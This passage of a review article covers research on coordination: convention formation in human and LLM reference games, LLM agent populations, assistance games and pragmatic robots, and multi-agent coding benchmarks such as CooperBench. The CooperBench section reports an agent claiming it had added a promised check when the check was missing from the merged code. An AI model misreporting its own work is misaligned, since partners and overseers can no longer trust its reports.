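| Accuracy, first block | 81% | 56% | 54% |
| Accuracy, last block | 93% | 99% | about 70% |
| Words per description, first block | 20 | 58 | in between |
| Words per description, last block | 6 | 56 | about 30 |
| Descriptions using only analogies | 68% | 5% | 24% |
| Descriptions using only geometry | 12% | 38% | 23% |

GPT-5 pairs and mixed pairs started at almost the same level, so the two copies of GPT-5 evidently did not understand each other's first descriptions especially well. But the GPT-5 pairs reached 86% by the second block, and the mixed pairs never caught up. This resembles the gap between self-play and cross-play in earlier cases, except that these players had 50 turns of feedback to close it.

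People tended to write descriptions like "the ice skater", while GPT-5 listed shapes and angles. Most of the remaining descriptions mixed the two styles. GPT-5-mini sorted the descriptions, so the breakdown is approximate. A long geometric description is not much of a burden for GPT-5, which can look back at the whole transcript, but a person has to remember it.

Jones and colleagues also measured word overlap between successive descriptions of the same figure, dividing the number of words that appear in both by the number that appear in either. If "leaping dancer" becomes "the dancer", the overlap is one word out of three, or 0.33. Overlap began at about 0.23 for both human pairs and mixed pairs, then rose to 0.43 for human pairs but only to 0.30 for mixed pairs. GPT-5 pairs ended at about twice the human figure.

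High overlap does not always mean better coordination. If a player cuts a 20-word description to six of the same words, the overlap is only 0.30. GPT-5 pairs had high overlap partly because they kept repeating long descriptions.

In most pairings, directors reused more of a description if it had worked the last time. The exception was GPT-5 directing a person, where success made no significant difference. People also wrote longer descriptions for GPT-5 than for other people.

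### Short messages do not close the gap

One possible explanation is that the players' goals differed slightly. People want to be understood without typing too much, while GPT-5 has no comparable reason to save words. If that were the whole problem, telling GPT-5 to be brief should solve it.

Jones and colleagues tried this in a second experiment with 142 people. They gave GPT-5 a new "humanlike" prompt, with instructions to use analogies, keep its descriptions very short and shorten them further as the game went on. Descriptions in mixed pairs became about as short as those in human pairs, with a similar mix of analogies and geometry. With this prompt, GPT-5 also reused more of the descriptions that had worked, and about 59% of its partners took it for a person, up from 12% with the original prompt.

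The new prompt raised accuracy slightly, but mixed pairs still did clearly worse than human pairs, and their words overlapped less. Two copies of GPT-5 with the same prompt were brief, consistent and very accurate, which is less surprising because the researchers had adjusted the prompt by watching such pairs play.

Jones and colleagues suggest that partners need a shared way of interpreting the figures before they can agree on names for them. Ji and colleagues' experiment gives this some indirect support. Before and after the game, players separately described other tangrams that they never discussed. Partners' descriptions of these became slightly more alike, especially for tangrams that resembled ones they had discussed. A pact therefore seems to involve more than attaching a label to one picture. The experiment included no AI systems, so it doesn't show that GPT-5 lacks this shared way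 of interpreting figures, but such a lack would explain why copying the style of human descriptions was not enough.

In mixed pairs, the person may also do most of the adapting, as people did with the self-play cooks in Overcooked. In a puzzle task in *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), people picked up GPT-4.1's terms for the pieces, even when these were awkward identifiers, but GPT-4.1 did not adapt to their vocabulary.

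### Why pairs of models got worse with baskets

A similar experiment seems to contradict the good results for GPT-5 pairs. In *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) used photographs of baskets instead of tangrams. (LVLMs, or large vision-language models, can process images as well as text.) The director described 12 baskets in order, and the matcher picked them out of a larger set. The two players could chat freely and kept the same roles for four rounds. The AI player was GPT-5.2 with its reasoning turned off.

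| Director | Matcher | Accuracy, first round | Average change per round, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 80% | +4.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 92% | −5.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | Person | 85% | −15.3 |
| Person | GPT-5.2 | lowest of the four | −1.1 (could be chance) |

Part of the decline had little to do with conventions, because GPT-5.2 sometimes described the baskets in the wrong order in later rounds. But it also added new details to descriptions that had already worked, which made it harder for people to recognise a basket they had matched before. Some matchers asked questions at first and then gave up.

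Zeng and colleagues also tried variations on the GPT-5.2 pairs, with at most two runs of each. With reasoning turned on, the pairs finished at 92% or 100%, so the decline may be specific to the original setting. Pairs of different models did worse. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro finished at 50% whichever model was the director. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 33% to 63% with one assignment of roles but fell from 25% to 8% when the roles were swapped.

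Members of both research teams then tried to reconcile their results in *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Paige and colleagues, 2026). They ran 40 five-round games between copies of GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.5, with baskets and fixed roles. In half the games, they asked the models to be concise but informative. In the other half, they explicitly told the models to shorten their descriptions, to one or two words in later rounds.

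Both models remained wordy under the gentler prompt. The blunt prompt cut word counts by 63% for GPT-5.2 and 76% for GPT-5.5. By the last round, GPT-5.5 was using fewer than three words per basket, such as "rect picnic" and "bunny red eye", and still got 97.5% right. Short labels occasionally failed when they fitted several baskets, as "dark round basket" did.

The earlier fall in accuracy is more likely to have come from missing pictures than from the prompts, baskets or fixed roles. In the first basket experiment, the models could reread the conversation from earlier rounds but no longer had the pictures that went with it. The new games restored those pictures, along with feedback on which baskets the matcher had placed correctly. They kept the baskets and fixed roles, and accuracy was high under both prompts, so the prompts explain only the difference in length. The researchers also corrected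 their code and changed how the matcher saw its progress, so the pictures may not be the only reason accuracy improved.

### Agreement without a shared history

Two copies of a model might use the same words without having agreed on them, because they were trained on the same text. To test this, *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) compares descriptions from players in different games as if the players had been partners. Each of these pseudo-pairs combines one round from each of two games, in which players described the same tangram at about the same stage. If players' shared wording comes from talking to each other, it should largely disappear in pseudo-pairs.

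In recordings of 42 human pairs, about one turn in five contained an expression that both partners used, and the odds of this were about seven times higher in real pairs than in pseudo-pairs. For GPT-5, the average share of such turns was 97.9% in real pairs and 98.2% in pseudo-pairs.

The second result is weaker evidence than it looks. GPT-5's turns were about eight times as long as people's, and a turn counted if it contained at least one shared expression. With scores so close to 100%, this measure could hardly detect a pact even if one existed. GPT-5 pairs also had fewer chances to form one, because a game ended if the director revealed the hidden tag that identified the target. On average, GPT-5 pairs referred to each piece 1.7 times, compared with 3.9 for people.

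People eventually used about 30% as many content words per round in their descriptions as they had at first, while GPT-5 still used about 90%. Neither had been told to be brief. *TRACE* (2026) reports a similar contrast from an experiment by Zhao and Conwell. Human pairs improved from 78% to 96% over six rounds of a tangram game, but pairs of vision-language models formed no comparable conventions.

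GPT-5 pairs improved a great deal in Jones and colleagues' experiment. They may have agreed on particular names, or each model may have learned which details distinguish the figures. Swapping partners halfway through the game would help distinguish these explanations, because only general skill at describing the figures would carry over to a new partner.

### Training a model to be brief and clear

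Models can also learn to shorten their descriptions through training. In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025) had a speaker model and a listener model play simulated games with four pictures. At each turn, the speaker produced four descriptions of the target, and the listener made a guess for each. They then trained the speaker to prefer the shortest successful description over any that were longer or had failed.

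Suppose the four descriptions are:

| Description | Words | Listener's guess |
|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | right |
| B | 5 | right |
| C | 3 | wrong |
| D | 9 | wrong |

The speaker learns to prefer B to the other three. If training rewarded only success, the speaker would prefer A and B to C and D, but would not learn to prefer B to A. If training rewarded only brevity, the speaker would prefer C to the others, even though C failed. When Vaduguru and colleagues tested both alternatives, speakers trained only for success used 7% more words as the game went on, and speakers trained only for brevity left the listener's accuracy close to chance.

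The combined method also worked with human listeners, although its training used no recordings of people forming conventions. Over a game with photographs, messages became 41% shorter and success rose by 16%. With tangrams, messages became 29% shorter and success rose by 27%. By the fourth time a picture came up, people responded 52% faster for photographs and 35% faster for tangrams.

So a person and a model can develop a convention, at least when only the model describes the pictures. Vaduguru and colleagues' listeners only chose pictures, so the model did not have to adopt a person's names for things. They also had only four pictures to choose from, compared with ten in Jones and colleagues' game.

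Hua, Wang and Artzi (2025), in *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation*, started from human conversation instead. They searched 2,000 television scripts for things that characters first describe at length and later mention more briefly. They then trained two small models, Gemma and Llama, to prefer the short version for a later mention and the full version for a first mention, since a partner who has never heard the full version may not understand the short one.

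The models played a word game in which the speaker describes an everyday object without naming it. Over six repetitions, Gemma's messages shrank from 42 characters to 31 and Llama's from 48 to 42, while the listener became more accurate. People got down to 17 characters. But the listener was another language model, and the figure for people leaves out about a third of the participants, who kept changing their descriptions, apparently because they misunderstood the instructions.

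### Whole groups of models

Conventions in Lewis's sense belong to populations rather than pairs. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli studied how a convention could spread through a group of 24 copies of a language model. At each step, two randomly chosen agents each picked a name from a list of ten letters. They gained 100 points if they matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent could see only its own last five interactions, and its prompt did not mention a wider group.

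With each of the four models tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three versions of Llama, the whole group settled on one letter, usually within about 15 rounds. Groups of up to 200 agents also settled on one letter. This is easier than naming tangrams, because the agents choose from a list of names and don't need to see anything in the same way. Every group consisted of copies of one model.

Groups settled on some letters much more often than others, even when individual agents had no initial preference. When Llama 3.1 could choose only Q or M, it picked each about half the time at first. An agent usually kept a letter that had just matched and switched after a mismatch, but agents with mirror-image histories behaved differently. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M next 85% of the time. With the letters reversed, an agent chose Q only 45% of the time. Differences like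 this accumulated until the groups favoured M.

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that the models may have recognised a well-known experiment from their training data. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) answers that even agents that recognise the game must still adapt to the choices they encounter. The dispute matters for showing that conventions arise spontaneously, but less for predicting whether copies of a model will coordinate, since a strategy learned from training data would work just as well.

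Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always used the rival letter, to see how many it would take to change an established convention. The share needed ranged from 2% of the group for one version of Llama (one agent out of 48) to 67% for another. A similar experiment with people had found a threshold of about 25%. Overturning the stronger letter took more agents, and Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the weaker one without any outside pressure. The agents' short memories probably made these changes easier, because after a few interactions with the newcomers an agent had no record that the old convention had worked.

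## Paperclips and staples: an assistant that must read its user's goal

An AI assistant is often in the position of the matcher in the naming games. It is supposed to pursue what its user wants, but only the user knows what that is, and the user may be working on the task instead of explaining the goal.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this situation as what researchers now usually call an assistance game. A person and a robot act in the same environment and both receive the reward *R*(*s*, *a*<sub>H</sub>, *a*<sub>R</sub>; *θ*). The reward depends on the situation *s*, the person's action *a*<sub>H</sub>, the robot's action *a*<sub>R</sub>, and *θ*, which describes what the person wants. The person knows *θ*, but the robot knows only how likely each value is. Dylan Hadfield-Menell told the AI safety podcast AXRP (2021) that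 this gap in information is the big difference between the two players.

The robot is value-aligned by construction, even before it knows what the person wants (*θ*). If the person wants coffee, the robot should want the person to have coffee, not want some itself. The robot will help more once it knows *θ*, so the person has a reason to choose actions that reveal *θ* as well as advance the task.

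### Two items, then ninety

The paper's main example involves a human, Harriet, and a robot, Robbie. The names come from co-author Stuart Russell's later book *Human Compatible* (2019), discussed in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020). Harriet makes two paperclips, one paperclip and one staple, or two staples. Robbie sees her choice and then makes 90 paperclips, 50 of each, or 90 staples. A paperclip is worth *t* and a staple 1 − *t*. Only Harriet knows *t*, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1.

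If Harriet ignored Robbie, she would make two of whichever item she valued more. Making one of each is worth 1 to her, which is never better than the larger of 2*t* and 2(1 − *t*), and equals it only when *t* is exactly one half. But suppose Robbie responds by making more of whatever she made:

| Harriet makes | Robbie makes | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 paperclips | 90 paperclips | 92*t* |
| 1 of each | 50 of each | 51 |
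| 2 staples | 90 staples | 92(1 − *t*) |

Making one of each is now best when 51 is at least 92*t* and at least 92(1 − *t*), which means *t* lies between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.446 and 0.554. If *t* is 0.49, for example, making one of each instead of two staples lowers the value of Harriet's own items by 0.02 but raises the total from 46.9 to 51.

Robbie's responses are also the best available. After seeing two paperclips, Robbie can infer that *t* is above 0.554 and averages about 0.78, so making 90 paperclips is worth about 70 on average, compared with 50 for making 50 of each. After seeing one of each, it can infer that *t* averages about one half, so making 90 of either item would be worth only about 45. The two strategies therefore form an equilibrium.

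Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found a similar benefit from teaching in a simulation where a person steers a robot round a grid to show it which areas are valuable. Across 500 random sets of preferences, the robot did better after instructive demonstrations, which visit more than one good area, than after efficient ones, which go straight to the best spot and stay there.

### The same choices with opposite meanings

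Now suppose that Robbie reads two staples as a request for paperclips and two paperclips as a request for staples. Harriet's total becomes 2(1 − *t*) + 90*t* = 2 + 88*t* if she makes two staples and 2*t* + 90(1 − *t*) = 90 − 88*t* if she makes two paperclips. Making one of each still gives 51. She should therefore make staples when *t* is above 49/88, or about 0.557, and paperclips when it is below 39/88, or about 0.443. When Robbie sees two staples, it can infer that she values paperclips, so its best response is to make 90 paperclips, and the reversed code is also an equilibrium.

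The reversed code wastes Harriet's own two items, but they hardly matter next to Robbie's 90. Averaged over all values of *t*, the plain code yields 69.3 and the reversed code 68.3. Mixing the codes is far worse. When *t* is 1, so that staples are worthless, the totals are:

| | Robbie reads the plain code | Robbie reads the reversed code |
|---|---|---|
| Harriet uses the plain code | 92 | 2 |
| Harriet uses the reversed code | 0 | 90 |

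This is nearly the corridor game again. Averaged over *t*, either mixture yields about 24 points, whereas they would average 51.5 if Robbie ignored Harriet and always made 50 of each. When Harriet makes two paperclips, Robbie should follow the plain code only if it is more than about 60% sure that she is using it.

Most people would expect the plain code here. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) gives a similar example in which a person presses a red or a blue button to ask a robot for a red or a blue object. Matching the colours seems natural, but the opposite pairing would also be an equilibrium. Fisac and colleagues suggest that robots will need to account for focal points. Focal points help with coloured buttons, but the light in Cat and Dog had no equally obvious meaning.

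The 2016 paper finds the best pair of policies by imagining a coordinator who instructs both players before the game begins. In a footnote, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a coordination problem arises if several pairs are optimal, but "defer this issue to future work". They add in their conclusion that programming both players to follow a set plan is infeasible in reality. Nikolaidis, Forlizzi and colleagues (2017) note in *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* that most real tasks have several equilibria.

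### Literal and teaching people

Even if the robot knows which signals are natural, it still has to judge whether the person is signalling at all. A literal person does the task as if the robot were not learning from them. A pedagogic person also chooses actions to inform the robot. A literal robot assumes that the person is literal, and a pragmatic robot assumes that the person is pedagogic.

Fisac and colleagues illustrate the difference with a simulated kitchen. The robot initially infers that the person is making salad, but she wants soup. When she waits instead of adding spinach, a pragmatic robot infers that someone who wanted salad would have added it, and switches to soup, while a literal robot keeps preparing salad. With four possible recipes, a pragmatic robot and a person who acted to teach it her goal made the right dish 97% of the time, against 46% for a literal pair. But the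 simulated person behaved exactly as the pragmatic robot assumed. When the researchers made her choices much more random, the success rates fell to 29% and 24%.

### Which wrong assumption costs more

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) uses a block-building game that also shows what happens when the assumption is wrong. Two blocks are already stacked. The person adds one block, then the robot adds another. The person wants either a low shape, which needs both new blocks at the side, or a tall shape, which needs one at the side and one on top.

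Suppose the robot initially gives the low shape a probability of 20%, and the person puts a block at the side. A literal person who wanted the low shape would always do this, and one who wanted the tall shape would do it half the time. The literal robot therefore raises the probability of the low shape to

(0.2 × 1) / (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 1/3.

The robot still thinks the tall shape is more likely, so it puts its block on top. If the person instead starts on top, it is certain she wants the tall shape. Either way, someone who wants the low shape cannot get it.

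A teaching person who wants the tall shape would start on top, since that leaves no doubt. The pragmatic robot expects this and takes a block at the side to mean the low shape. If 20% of people really do want the low shape, the chances of finishing the right one are:

| | Pragmatic robot | Literal robot |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching person | 100% | 80% |
| Literal person | 60% | 80% |

The 60% arises because half of the literal people who want the tall shape start at the side, and the robot misreads them.

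Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, proved that the four pairs have this ranking, allowing for ties, in every common-payoff game:

1. With a teaching person, the pragmatic robot does at least as well as the literal robot, because it is the best response to such a person.
2. With a literal robot, a teaching person does at least as well as a literal one, because teaching means choosing actions that work at least as well with that robot.
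3. With a literal person, the literal robot does at least as well as the pragmatic robot, because it is the best response to such a person.

Treating a literal person as a teacher is therefore always at least as bad as treating a teacher literally. But which robot to build also depends on how many users teach. In the block game, the pragmatic robot is still the better choice if more than half do.

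Milli and Dragan then tested the robots on routes that 60 people had taken across a grid towards a goal worth 10 points. Each of the grid's three tile colours was either safe or deducted 2 points, giving eight possible sets of rules. Some participants earned money only for their own points. Others were told that another person would learn from their route and that they would also earn that learner's points. The robots had to infer the rules from the routes.

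As predicted, the pragmatic robot did worse with people who were not teaching than the literal robot did with people who were. More surprisingly, even with people who were trying to teach, the pragmatic robot scored slightly worse than the literal one, though this difference could be chance. Not all of these people taught in the way the robot was designed for, since the teaching model described only 70% of them better than the literal model did. But the pragmatic robot still outscored the literal one in simulations with that mixture, so people must also have departed from the model in other ways.

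Using a model that predicted people's actions better did not solve the problem, and Milli and Dragan proved that such a model can even make a robot worse at inferring goals. Some actions make sense under only one goal, so they are easy to interpret. A model can score well overall by predicting those actions accurately while misjudging the ambiguous ones, where the robot most needs help. The data are limited because participants believed they were teaching another person, and people may teach a robot differently.

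Lazarski and Fernández Fisac respond that a pragmatic robot gives people more control even if its model of them is inaccurate. In the block game, someone who wants the low shape can get it from the pragmatic robot by starting at the side, but can't get it from the literal robot at all. The argument works well for users who can learn how the robot interprets their actions, but less well for someone who uses the robot once and starts at the side by chance.

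Their method works out what a literal person would do, how a literal robot would respond, how a teaching person would use that response, and how a pragmatic robot should interpret the teaching person's actions. Starting from what people would do alone supplies a focal point, much as random play does in off-belief learning. They proved that this single round of reasoning reaches an optimal equilibrium if every goal has its own distinguishing action and signalling carries no penalty. The paperclip game doesn't meet the first condition, because three actions cannot distinguish every value of *t*. The method also assumes that the teaching person is almost perfectly rational, and the researchers tested it only by calculation, not with people.

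### Learning how people act

A robot can also learn how people behave from the people themselves. This is difficult when the robot doesn't know their goal either, since an unexpected action might reflect an unusual goal or an unusual habit. Nikolaidis and colleagues dealt with this by having the person and the robot swap roles in a virtual practice task. In their normal roles, the robot learned how the person acted, and after the swap it learned what the person wanted it to do. In tests with people, this training made teamwork more fluent and increased trust in the robot.

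*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) applied assistance games to a much larger problem. A person builds a house in the video game Minecraft while an AI assistant, which can't see the plan, tries to help. There are over 10<sup>400</sup> possible houses. Both players gain 1 point for each correct change to a block and lose 1 for each mistake. A standard learning method produced assistants that did almost nothing, probably because most of their early attempts to build were mistakes. AssistanceZero instead trains a neural network to predict both the finished house and the person's next action, and uses these predictions to plan ahead.

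The assistant trains with a fixed model of the person, as some of the Overcooked agents did, so it doesn't have to choose between equilibria. To find a realistic model, Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people building houses, alone or with an experienced player, and compared eight candidate models. The table shows how much of the house some of these models completed alone.

| Builder | After 5 minutes | After 20 minutes |
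|---|---|---|
| Real people | 42% | 95% |
| Models trained only to maximise reward | 96–97% | 100% |
| Imitation of the recordings | 17% | 71% |
| Imitation combined with planning | 44% | 91% |

When Laidlaw and colleagues paired each assistant with every model, the assistants trained with the reward-maximising models did worst. These models resemble the rational user that much of the theory assumes. The researchers chose the combined model to train their final assistant.

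Sixteen people then built a house alone, with this assistant, with an assistant trained to imitate an expert helper, and with a human expert. They rated the AssistanceZero assistant's usefulness at 3.1 out of 5, the imitation-trained assistant's at 1.7 and the human expert's at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer building actions with the AssistanceZero assistant than alone. Participants were impressed by how it learned from corrections. When someone broke one or two wrongly placed blocks, it often removed the others. A small sample of real behaviour was evidently enough for a useful assistant in this game, where a mistaken guess is easy to see and undo.

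### Learning a code together

A person and an assistant who work together repeatedly could develop a code as they go. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, studied how well this can work over *T* rounds. The person's goal may change from round to round, and the assistant sees only the person's action and the reward they both receive. The researchers measure the shortfall

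(1 − 1/*e*) × (total from the best fixed pair of policies) − (total actually earned).

The factor 1 − 1/*e* is about 63%. They proved that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share in the long run, unless two classes of computational problems that most researchers believe are different turn out to be the same.

In their solution, the person's algorithm plans for both players, carries out the person's half, and rarely changes the plan. The assistant tries different responses to each of the person's actions and adapts quickly to what earns reward. The total shortfall then grows no faster than about *T*<sup>3/4</sup>, so the average per round shrinks towards zero. If the two agree beforehand on a code that lets the person announce each new plan through a series of actions, the bound falls to about √*T*. Ignoring smaller terms, halving the bound on the average shortfall takes 16 times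 as many rounds without the code and 4 times as many with it. It is not known whether any method can match the faster rate without prior agreement.

These guarantees require the person to follow a prescribed algorithm, which real users would not do. They also require the assistant to find out after every round how well it did. The study included no human participants.

### Asking instead of guessing

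Robbie could also ask Harriet what she wants. Suppose it sees her make two paperclips. If it knows she uses the plain code, making 90 paperclips is worth about 70 on average, and learning the exact value of *t* would add almost nothing. If it thinks the two codes are equally likely, its best choice without more information is 50 of each, worth 50. A clear answer would raise the expected value to about 70, so asking is worthwhile if the burden on Harriet is less than about 20.

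Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues built a language-model assistant that makes this kind of comparison (*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, 2026). It lists what the user might mean, simulates the answers to possible questions, and asks only if the expected improvement outweighs the burden of asking. On a benchmark of household tasks, it satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions, and it asked roughly a fifth as many questions. When users could easily correct a mistake afterwards, it often acted first and left the correction to them.

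Language models stood in for human users, though the researchers deliberately gave the assistant a different model of the user from the one that produced the answers. Ordinary reasoning models were worse at deciding when to ask, and they generally asked fewer questions at higher reasoning effort.

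## Two coding agents: when talking does not fix it

Robbie and Harriet could clear up their confusion with one question and one answer. Talking ought to work just as well for any agents with the same goal, since one can announce a plan for the others to follow, as Hammond and colleagues point out.

### Why a shared goal makes talk believable

Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, set out this argument for economists. Cheap talk is messages that don't directly affect anyone's payoff. In their example, Susan and Roberto want to eat together in a town with three good restaurants and a worse one at the railway station. Each gets 3 if they meet at a good restaurant, 1 if they meet at the station, and 0 or less if they miss each other. If each picks a good restaurant at random, they meet a third of the time and average 1. They also get 1 each if they both go to the station because it is the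 focal point. If Susan tells Roberto which good restaurant she is going to, they each get 3.

Roberto can believe her because her message is self-signalling, meaning that she wants him to believe it only if it is true. It is also self-committing, meaning that if she thinks he believes it, she wants to do as she said. In a common-payoff game, a speaker never gains by misleading a partner about her plan, because a partner who knows the plan can choose the reply that is best for both. In Farrell and Rabin's version of the ordinary stag hunt, by contrast, a hunter who goes after rabbits gets 8 if the other hunts stag and 7 if the other hunts rabbits too, so she would like the other to expect her to hunt stag whatever she plans to do.

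The argument depends on four conditions:

1. The two share a language. Roberto could treat everything Susan says as noise, and she would then have no reason to say anything meaningful. Farrell and Rabin call this absurd between people who speak the same language, but they have to assume that listeners start from the usual meaning of words. Lo (2007), in *Language and Coordination Games*, likewise notes that adding a round of talk to a game does not make coordination the only prediction.
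2. They have time to finish talking before they act. If both announce a restaurant at once, they may name different ones, and are then no better off than the walkers in the corridor. More talk solves this, but only if there is time for it.
3. They know what they have to settle. Susan and Roberto have one open question, and both know what it is.
4. They keep to the plan. Susan has every reason to go where she said, but the argument takes for granted that she can find the place.

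### Two features in the same code

Programming is a good test of these conditions because researchers can run the finished program to see whether two agents' work fits together. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents 652 tasks built from 12 open-source libraries. In each task, two AI agents start from the same code and each has to add a different feature. The two features usually require changes to overlapping code, but they are compatible, since the researchers wrote a joint solution that passes every test.

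Each agent receives only the description of its own feature and works in its own copy of the code. It can message its partner at any time, and the message appears in the partner's next prompt. Software then merges their changes. The agents share a score, since they succeed only if the merged code passes the tests for both features. For comparison, Khatua and colleagues also gave both features to a single agent.

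| Model | One agent, both features | Two agents, one feature each |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 22% | 13% |
| Qwen3-30B | 6% | 5% |

Larger teams did worse still. In a small experiment with 46 tasks, success fell from 69% with two agents to 30% with four.

Up to a fifth of the agents' actions were messages, but blocking messages made no significant difference to success. GPT-5 pairs succeeded 27.9% of the time with or without them. Messages did reduce merge conflicts, which arise when two agents change the same lines. With ordinary merging alone, GPT-5 pairs would have succeeded 20% of the time with messages and 14% without. But Khatua and colleagues also used software that resolves simple conflicts automatically, and this removed the difference because the messages had mostly prevented conflicts that the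 software could have fixed afterwards.

To find out what went wrong, the researchers read through 50 failed runs and sorted the causes into three types:

- Expectation (42%): one agent explained what it was doing, but its partner carried on as if that work did not exist.
- Commitment (32%): an agent did not do what it had promised. One promised to add a check at lines 100–104 and later reported it done, but the check was missing from the merged code.
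- Communication (26%): the agents failed to exchange what they needed to know. One asked its partner which approach it preferred and never got an answer.

Because the agents worked in separate copies, neither could look at the other's code to check a promise.

### Ten messages about line numbers

One failed task involved Jinja, a tool for generating web pages and other text. Its "groupby" function sorts items into groups, such as users by city. The first agent had to add a setting called `case_sensitive`, off by default, which decides whether "CA" and "ca" count as different cities. The second had to add `reverse`, which puts the groups in descending order. Both settings belong in the same list at the top of the function, so the two changes were bound to conflict.

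The agents exchanged ten messages, totaling over 3,000 words, almost entirely about which lines each would edit. They agreed that the second agent would put `reverse` right after `case_sensitive`. The second agent then added both settings to its own copy and reported that `case_sensitive` was on by default. The first agent had mentioned earlier that it should be off, but neither noticed the contradiction. Khatua and colleagues point out that one message confirming the value would have prevented the failure.

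The agents easily agreed on the order of the two settings, and either order could have worked. But the default value was in the first agent's instructions, which the second agent had never seen. CooperBench therefore tests more than the ability to choose between equally good plans. Even with a coordination-friendly definition like the one Hayler and colleagues tested, the second agent would not have known what the first agent's user wanted.

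### Newer models and the partner's instructions

The gap has narrowed with newer models. *RELIC* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 solved 55.5% of the 652 tasks alone and 50.5% in pairs. These pairs could also fetch each other's code, so the newer model may not be the only reason the gap narrowed. According to the project's own report on the GPT-5.5 runs (CooperBench, 2026), sharing code also caused a new problem, because both agents sometimes copied each other's work and ended up with a solution to only one of the features.

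Du and colleagues also found that 183 of the tasks were flawed, mostly because the tests required something the descriptions did not state. For example, a setting called "compress" in one description is called "compression" in the tests. Without these tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 66% alone and 59% in pairs, so the flawed tasks don't explain the gap.

Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, tried to separate missing information from poor coordination. Their agents work for two different developers, whose requests a single program can satisfy. In some tasks both requests change the same code. In others the two pieces of code have to fit together. One agent might write a function that returns a list, for example, while the other's code expects a dictionary (a set of labelled entries). Either format would do if both used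 it. Claude Opus 4.8 had these success rates on 85 tasks:

| Arrangement | Same code | Pieces that must fit |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 86% |
| Two agents, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% |
| Two agents, aware of each other but unable to talk | 26% | 60% |
| Two agents with messages, best version | 32% | 77% |
| Two agents with messages and each other's requests | 56% | 83% |
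| One agent after the other | 54% | 77% |

Showing each agent the other's request helped far more on the same-code tasks than letting them talk. However, the researchers also told these agents to solve both problems together, which may account for some of the difference. In 15% of the conversations, one agent withdrew and the other did all the work, effectively returning to a single agent.

Missing information was only part of the problem. Agents that were not shown their partner's request still discussed the right piece of code in 88% of conversations about same-code tasks, and reached a concrete agreement in 59%. But they left about a third of the messages unread, and read less than a quarter before starting to edit. Some pairs agreed on a correct design and then failed because each agent left the merging to the other.

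The problem also occurs outside programming. *CoCoBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on simulated household tasks and found that communication only partly closed the gap between separate agents and a central planner.

The best recent models may be better at finding out what a partner knows. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models as teammates, scoring each only on tasks it could solve alone. In one kind of task, a teammate knew the fact that decided the answer but did not realise it mattered. Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each succeeded more than 90% of the time, and the weaker GPT-6 Luna 20%. But the conversations took place in rounds, so the models did not have to notice a message while busy with something else.

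### Organisation from outside

If one agent should announce the plan, one remedy is to appoint a leader, but naming one in the prompt is not enough. In *When Agents Coordinate* (2026), teams whose prompt named a leader did not send noticeably more of their messages through any one agent. Giving the leader a real job can help. GPT-5.5 solved 61.8% of the CooperBench tasks in teams where a lead agent combined the members' work, more than it solved alone. Most of the teams' remaining failures came from the lead combining the pieces badly. In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026), teams of strong agents under a lead did better than a single agent but cost 3 to 7 times as much.

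Du and colleagues tested Relic, their system with no permanent leader, on 47 CooperBench tasks, using Claude Opus 4.6 throughout. One agent alone solved 26, two ordinary peers solved 13, and two peers under Relic solved 28. The difference between 26 and 28 could easily be chance, but Relic more than doubled the peers' score.

Relic gives the agents a procedure for working together. Each agent still works on its own feature in its own copy of the code, then submits its finished changes for the other to review. The system combines their work, and both agents must confirm that they are submitting the same final version. Agents can also propose rules when they notice a problem. Once a rule is validated and approved, the software enforces it, for example by holding up a change until there are test results for the current code. This procedure gives the agents set points to check each other's work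 and makes a broken promise easier to catch.

The 47 tasks don't show which part of Relic made the difference. Having to agree on one final version may account for much of it, because the agents have to deal with the combined code before they finish. A separate experiment shows that enforcing rules can help. Du and colleagues gave new agents the rules that earlier teams had developed. The agents passed 25% of the tests without the rules, 35% when they could read them, and 41% when the software also enforced them.

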